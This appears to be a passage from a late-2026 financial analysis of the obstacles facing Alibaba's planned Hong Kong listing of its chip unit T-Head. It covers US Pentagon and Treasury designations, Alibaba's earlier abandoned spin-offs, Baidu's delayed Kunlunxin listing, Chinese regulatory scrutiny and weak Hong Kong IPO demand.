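Americans would face a stricter ban if the Treasury put Alibaba or T-Head on a different list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Americans may not buy the publicly traded shares of companies on that list, so the exception for trading shares would not help. Neither Alibaba nor T-Head was known to be on it in early December. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the 2025 act requires reports to Congress on whether companies on the Pentagon's list also belong on the Treasury's.

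### Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of companies that it says are controlled by China's military or contribute to China's defense industry. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires the list, which had 188 entries in June, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). The department also added Baidu, Kunlunxin's parent, that month.

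The list doesn't stop Americans from buying Alibaba's or T-Head's shares. It restricts the Pentagon's purchases from companies on the list and those they control. From 2027 the limits are also expected to cover Pentagon purchases of goods and services made by companies on the list but sold by other suppliers, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). T-Head has no known business with the Pentagon, so it should lose little directly.

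The designation's indirect effects could be larger than its direct ones. Alibaba said in its lawsuit that it was losing supporters in the United States, where its business depends on partners' trust. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the designation "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains". Alibaba is making these arguments in a case it wants to win, but some American funds may still avoid T-Head because of the designation, even where the law lets them buy. A cautious fund could disagree with the Pentagon and still worry that harsher measures might follow.

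Alibaba sued in June and denies any link to China's military. Dent (2026), in *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*, reported in July that a judge had ordered a reprieve. Alibaba had dropped dozens of lobbyists after the US put it on its list of Chinese military companies. In October, a federal judge ruled that the government can't deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because they use lobbying firms that also work for Alibaba. The ruling makes it easier for Alibaba to hire lobbyists again, but it didn't remove Alibaba from the list.

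Companies can be removed from the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, in June, and the company sued the same month. It was off the list by 10 November, according to a headline on 东方财富网. Its case differs from Alibaba's because the Pentagon had added it partly on the basis of indirect state ownership.

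## What could delay or stop the listing?

Weak demand for new shares is the best-documented threat to T-Head's listing. Hong Kong's technology index fell for three straight months to October 2026, and several companies called off their offerings days before trading was due to start. Chinese regulators have also slowed some technology listings, though most of the evidence concerns companies unlike T-Head. Alibaba could also change its mind about the listing, as it did with its cloud and logistics businesses. A delay looks more likely than a cancellation, because Alibaba doesn't need the money soon and can wait for a better price.

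### Alibaba's earlier spin-offs

In March 2023, Alibaba announced that it would split itself into six business groups, five of which could raise outside money. Its board approved plans for three businesses that May, according to TMTPost's *Cainiao Set to be First Alibaba Unit to Launch Hong Kong IPO*. The cloud unit was to separate within 12 months, the grocery chain Freshippo was to list within six to 12 months, and the logistics unit Cainiao was to list within 12 to 18 months, but none of them met its target.

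| Business | Plan | How far it went | Reason for stopping | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud unit | Full separation from Alibaba | Board approval | American chip controls | Canceled in November 2023 |
| Freshippo | IPO | Board approval | Market conditions | On hold since November 2023, no listing known |
| Cainiao | Hong Kong IPO, with Alibaba keeping control | Exchange clearance and a public draft prospectus | Strategic importance to Alibaba | Withdrawn in March 2024 |
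| Banma (car software) | Hong Kong IPO, with Alibaba keeping over 30% | Exchange clearance and a public draft prospectus | Not stopped | Application updated in 2026, no listing known |

Freshippo's listing ran into trouble because of a low valuation. TMTPost cited a Bloomberg report that the listing would value the chain at around $4 billion, less than half the original $10 billion target, because investors had lost interest in consumer stocks. T-Head could face a similar shortfall if chip shares keep falling.

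Banma's application shows how long the process can take after the exchange clears a spin-off. Banma updated its draft with 2025 accounts in about March 2026, and it still had no known listing more than 15 months after the clearance. But Banma resembles T-Head less than the other units do, because Alibaba owned only 44.72% of it in August 2025 and told shareholders that it didn't control Banma's decisions.

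### Could American chip controls stop this spin-off too?

Alibaba's plan to spin off its cloud unit is the most worrying precedent, because American export controls ended it. Alibaba had intended to give all its shares in the unit to its own shareholders. It stood by the plan in September 2023 even after Daniel Zhang, who had stepped down as head of Alibaba to concentrate on the spin-off, unexpectedly left the cloud unit too.

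On 17 October 2023, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Alibaba canceled the spin-off of its cloud unit on 16 November. It said the controls had made the unit's prospects uncertain, so a full separation might not increase shareholder value as intended. Alibaba's New York shares fell about 9% that day.

In November 2026, the American rule on rented computing power took effect nine days after Alibaba disclosed the T-Head plan, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity.

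However, the controls affect Alibaba's cloud unit and T-Head differently. The cloud unit bought advanced chips and rented them out, so it had less to sell when it couldn't buy them. T-Head sells chips, so the controls bring it customers and hurt it mainly through its suppliers. For T-Head, the closest equivalent to the 2023 rules would be a measure that stopped its foundry from maintaining the foundry's machines or cut off T-Head's supply of memory chips, and the November rules did neither.

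Alibaba plans to keep control of T-Head, which could still turn to it for money and orders. Alibaba's cloud unit would not have had that support after its planned spin-off. It would have had to pay for its own data centers just as its supply of chips became uncertain.

Alibaba was not known to have cancelled the plan as of early December, but that is weak evidence that the plan is safe. Alibaba took 30 days to react to a rule in 2023, and 30 days after the latest rule is 19 December. Wu's comments are more reassuring. On the day the latest rule took effect, he said T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027.

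### Is Cainiao a closer precedent?

Cainiao followed almost the same route as T-Head. On 26 September 2023, Alibaba announced that the exchange had cleared the spin-off and that Alibaba would keep more than half of Cainiao. The remaining conditions were the same as T-Head's. The main difference is that Cainiao published its draft prospectus immediately. Bloomberg's sources expected the listing to raise at least $1 billion.

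Alibaba withdrew Cainiao's listing application on 26 March 2024, citing Cainiao's strategic importance, and offered up to $3.75 billion to buy out the other shareholders. Applications normally expired after six months, so Cainiao would have had to renew its application around then anyway.

The same argument could apply to T-Head. If Alibaba comes to depend on T-Head for most of its new chips, it may not want outside shareholders to have a say in how T-Head prices and allocates them. Canceling would also be cheaper than it was with Cainiao, since T-Head had no outside shareholders to buy out when Alibaba announced the plan.

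Alibaba's stated reasons for listing T-Head don't show how committed it is to the plan. They are close to standard wording. Alibaba gave nearly the same reasons for listing Cainiao, then withdrew that listing six months later, and it repeated most of them for Banma.

Alibaba's record is a reason for caution, but it is a small sample. The three plans from 2023 came out of one reorganization and ran into the same weak market. Unlike the units in those plans, T-Head has listed rivals that investors have valued very highly.

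### Why is Kunlunxin taking so long?

Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, is the best comparison outside Alibaba. It also designs AI accelerators, its largest customer is its parent, and it applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong.

Kunlunxin filed on 1 January 2026 and had not listed by 17 November, 320 days later. That day, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company would keep pursuing the listing and update the market when appropriate, 新浪网 reported. If T-Head's application took as long, T-Head would still be unlisted in late July 2027.

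Kunlunxin's original application would normally have expired on 1 July, seven weeks before the exchange announced its temporary extension to 12 months. Kunlunxin has therefore probably renewed it, although Baidu hasn't said so.

In May, Kunlunxin also began preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. Securities Daily described this as pursuing both listings in parallel. Before applying to the Shanghai exchange, a company must go through "tutoring", in which an investment bank prepares its managers and internal controls for a public listing. It isn't clear how far Kunlunxin has got since May.

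Baidu is not known to have explained the delay. The work of adding a Shanghai listing, which requires the company to satisfy a second set of rules and keep its disclosures consistent, can explain at most part of it. Kunlunxin had already waited more than four months in Hong Kong before it began that work.

Price may be another reason for delay. In June, The Information reported that Kunlunxin wanted a valuation of $50 billion in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Technology shares then fell sharply, which would give the company good reason to wait.

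The same report said Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. If it is true, some of Kunlunxin's new orders would reflect demand for its shares more than for its chips, and regulators could reasonably ask how much it would sell without the offering. There is no known report of T-Head making such a request.

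Kunlunxin's experience is stronger evidence about when T-Head will list than about whether it will. Baidu hasn't withdrawn Kunlunxin's application, and T-Head isn't known to be preparing a second listing in Shanghai.

### Are Chinese regulators holding back technology listings?

Mainland regulators have become stricter. The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges accepted only six new applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). They also ended more reviews without a listing, particularly reviews of chip companies.

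The fall from 242 to six overstates the change because companies usually rush to apply in June, before their annual accounts become too old to use. The figures also don't cover Hong Kong. They matter directly to Kunlunxin's plans in Shanghai, but for T-Head they are only a sign of how Chinese authorities view chip listings.

Regulators have slowed humanoid-robot companies' IPOs for reasons that could also apply to T-Head. AsiaOne's *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials were checking whether these companies' high valuations and revenue from state-backed projects reflected real commercial demand. The main trigger was robot maker Unitree's volatile trading debut.

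T-Head's revenue raises a similar question, because its main buyer is probably its parent, Alibaba. If the CSRC wanted to know how much T-Head would sell without Alibaba's support, it would need more than the number of outside customers.

Reuters reported in November that the CSRC had gone further, telling some law firms it would not approve overseas listings by "red-chip" companies (AsiaOne, *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China*, 2026). These companies operate in China but are registered abroad, often in a tax haven. T-Head is registered in Shanghai and would issue H shares, so the reported ban doesn't apply to it. The ban would apply to a company structured like Cainiao, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. It could help T-Head slightly by leaving fewer companies competing for the CSRC's time and investors' money.

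The best evidence that the CSRC can delay a Hong Kong listing comes from Hand, a mainland software company. It applied in December 2025, applied again in July and gave up in September. Hand told Beijing Business Today (北京商报) that the process couldn't move forward, and guessed that the CSRC was giving priority to companies that needed money more, because so many wanted to list in Hong Kong.

If that guess is right, T-Head might have to wait too, because its parent has tens of billions of dollars in cash. But Beijing wants to replace foreign AI chips, which could give T-Head a higher priority than a software company. Hand was only guessing, and in its public explanation it mentioned the economy, the capital markets and its own plans, not the CSRC.

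The CSRC isn't blocking every AI chip company from listing in Hong Kong. On 10 November, the day Alibaba disclosed its plan, Denglin became the third Chinese designer of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, to list there, according to 东方财富网's *登临科技登陆港交所 国内AI GPGPU市场排名第三* (2026). As a mainland company, Denglin needed the CSRC to complete its filing first.

It isn't known whether the CSRC has accepted T-Head's filing or asked the company any questions. On 12 November, Securities Daily still listed the filing among the unfinished steps. The lack of news since then means little, because T-Head's application is confidential.

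Regulators in Hong Kong have also become stricter. On 13 October, the Securities and Futures Commission acted against two groups it suspected of manipulating demand for IPO shares. It froze about HK$4.7 billion in assets and had trading in the tea-shop chain ChaPanda (茶百道) suspended, Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported. None of this involves T-Head, but banks may now check large orders more carefully.

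### How weak is the Hong Kong market?

The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 11.73% in October, its third monthly fall in a row, according to 中金在线's *港股10月收官* (2026). The broader Hang Seng Index lost 5.36%. 曾 (2026) reported in *跌近3% 恒生科技指数再创年内新低* that the technology index closed at a low for the year on 29 October, when the AI chip designer Iluvatar CoreX fell more than 8% and SMIC more than 5%.

T-Head could still go ahead with its offering after a fall of this size. Suppose it was valued at $25 billion and could raise $2.5 billion by selling 10% of its shares. If its value fell by as much as the index did in October, to about $22 billion, it would have to sell 11.3% to raise the same amount. The greater danger is that investors won't order enough shares at any price Alibaba would accept.

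New shares have done much worse since the summer:

| Period in 2026 | New listings | Fell below the offer price on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 85 | 12 (14%) |
| July to 23 October | 33 | 16 (48%) |
| July to about 11 November | 37 | 18 (49%) |

The first two rows come from Wallstreetcn and the last from Securities Times. By November, 27 of those 37 companies were trading below their offer price, some by as much as 70%.

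Since September, four companies have postponed their Hong Kong listings after opening their offerings, according to 证券时报's *港股延迟上市再“+1”！企业等待更合适上市窗口* (2026). One was Slender West Lake, a tourism company, which postponed three days before its planned debut. Individual investors using borrowed money had at one point ordered more than 3,000 times the shares available to them, Wallstreetcn reported. Strong public demand therefore doesn't guarantee a listing, particularly when most of the shares are meant for institutions.

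By late October 2026, about 20 companies with mainland-listed shares had dropped plans for a Hong Kong listing or spin-off that year, according to Beijing Business Today. The most relevant is Goertek, an electronics manufacturer. On 13 October it abandoned the spin-off of Goertek Microelectronics, which makes sensors and other small components. It cited changes in the outside environment and both companies' plans. Like Alibaba, Goertek is a listed parent that wanted a separate Hong Kong listing for a technology subsidiary, and it could keep the business if it dropped the listing.

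#### What does Denglin's debut suggest?

Denglin sold its shares at HK$231 each and raised about HK$1.4 billion. Orders covered the public part of the offering 2.11 times and the international part only 1.34 times, according to 东方财富网's *新股定价丨登临科技今日上市，获逾2倍认购，每股定价231港元，一手中签率100%* (2026). Everyone who applied for the minimum of 25 shares received them.

Denglin Technology's shares closed 7.79% below the offer price on their first day, as 中国经济网's *登临科技募14亿港元首日破发 通富微电光大理财浮亏7.8%* (2026) reported. On 19 November they fell as low as HK$169.10, about 27% below the offer price, according to CNFOL. By contrast, Biren's shares rose about 76% on their first day in Hong Kong in January.

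The T-Head listing would reportedly raise $2 billion to $3 billion (about HK$16 billion to HK$23 billion), or 11 to 17 times what Denglin raised. But T-Head is a much larger business with a parent that buys its chips, and it may attract some funds that had no interest in Denglin. Denglin's debut shows that investors no longer buy shares in every Chinese AI chip designer at the offer price, but it is weaker evidence of what they would pay for one of the largest.

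#### Can good companies still list?

Some recent Hong Kong listings have risen sharply. Securities Times reported that the energy-storage company Yuanxin (远信储能) rose 59% on 9 November, and that two technology companies that listed after August more than doubled on their first day. Hong Kong had 119 new listings by late October, up from 76 a year earlier. They raised HK$391.5 billion, almost twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Beijing Business Today.

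These totals show that the market can handle large offerings, but they include the first-half boom. Lai Yeye, chief strategist at the investment bank SPDB International, gave Securities Times three reasons for the later weakness. Too many companies had listed close together, about HK$399 billion of locked-up shares became free to sell in September, and companies kept asking for prices based on the first half even as rising interest rates and doubts about AI pushed down shares in similar companies.

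The last of these is the easiest for T-Head to avoid, because it hasn't set a price. But a lower price doesn't always keep the shares from falling. Tong Ren Tang Healthcare postponed its offering in March, when it was asking HK$7.30 to HK$8.30 a share. It listed in July at HK$5.50, about 25% below the bottom of that range, and its shares still closed 39% lower on the first day.

Liang Youting of the accounting body CPA Australia told Securities Times that early 2027 could bring a recovery if AI and chip shares stabilize first. Many institutions judge their performance by calendar year, so they grow cautious late in the year and set new budgets in January. T-Head could benefit from a recovery if it has its approvals by then. It could also wait longer, since its application will stay valid until September 2027 if it qualifies for the exchange's extension.

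### Which obstacles matter most?

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each obstacle could delay or stop T-Head's listing.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Event that would show it had been cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak demand for new shares | Strong: falling prices, poor debuts and postponed offerings, including by technology companies | T-Head announces a final price and its shares start trading |
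| 2. A slow CSRC filing | Moderate: Hand's account and stricter treatment of other technology listings, but Denglin got through | The CSRC publishes its confirmation that T-Head's filing is complete |
| 3. A change of mind at Alibaba | Moderate: it canceled or shelved all three plans from 2023 | Alibaba and T-Head give final approval and T-Head issues its prospectus |
| 4. American controls on T-Head's suppliers | Weak as a threat to the listing: the latest rules also increase demand for Chinese chips | T-Head delivers the V900 in large numbers |
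| 5. Objections to T-Head's dependence on Alibaba | Weak: the exchange has already cleared the spin-off | T-Head publishes its near-final prospectus after the hearing |

T-Head needs the CSRC's confirmation before the hearing, and the listing could still be delayed after it. Junxin, a mainland waste-treatment company, passed its hearing but announced in September that it would wait for better market conditions.

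If Kunlunxin publishes a near-final prospectus before T-Head does, that would show that regulators will accept a chip designer that depends heavily on its parent. Kunlunxin's offer price would then show what investors will pay for such a company.
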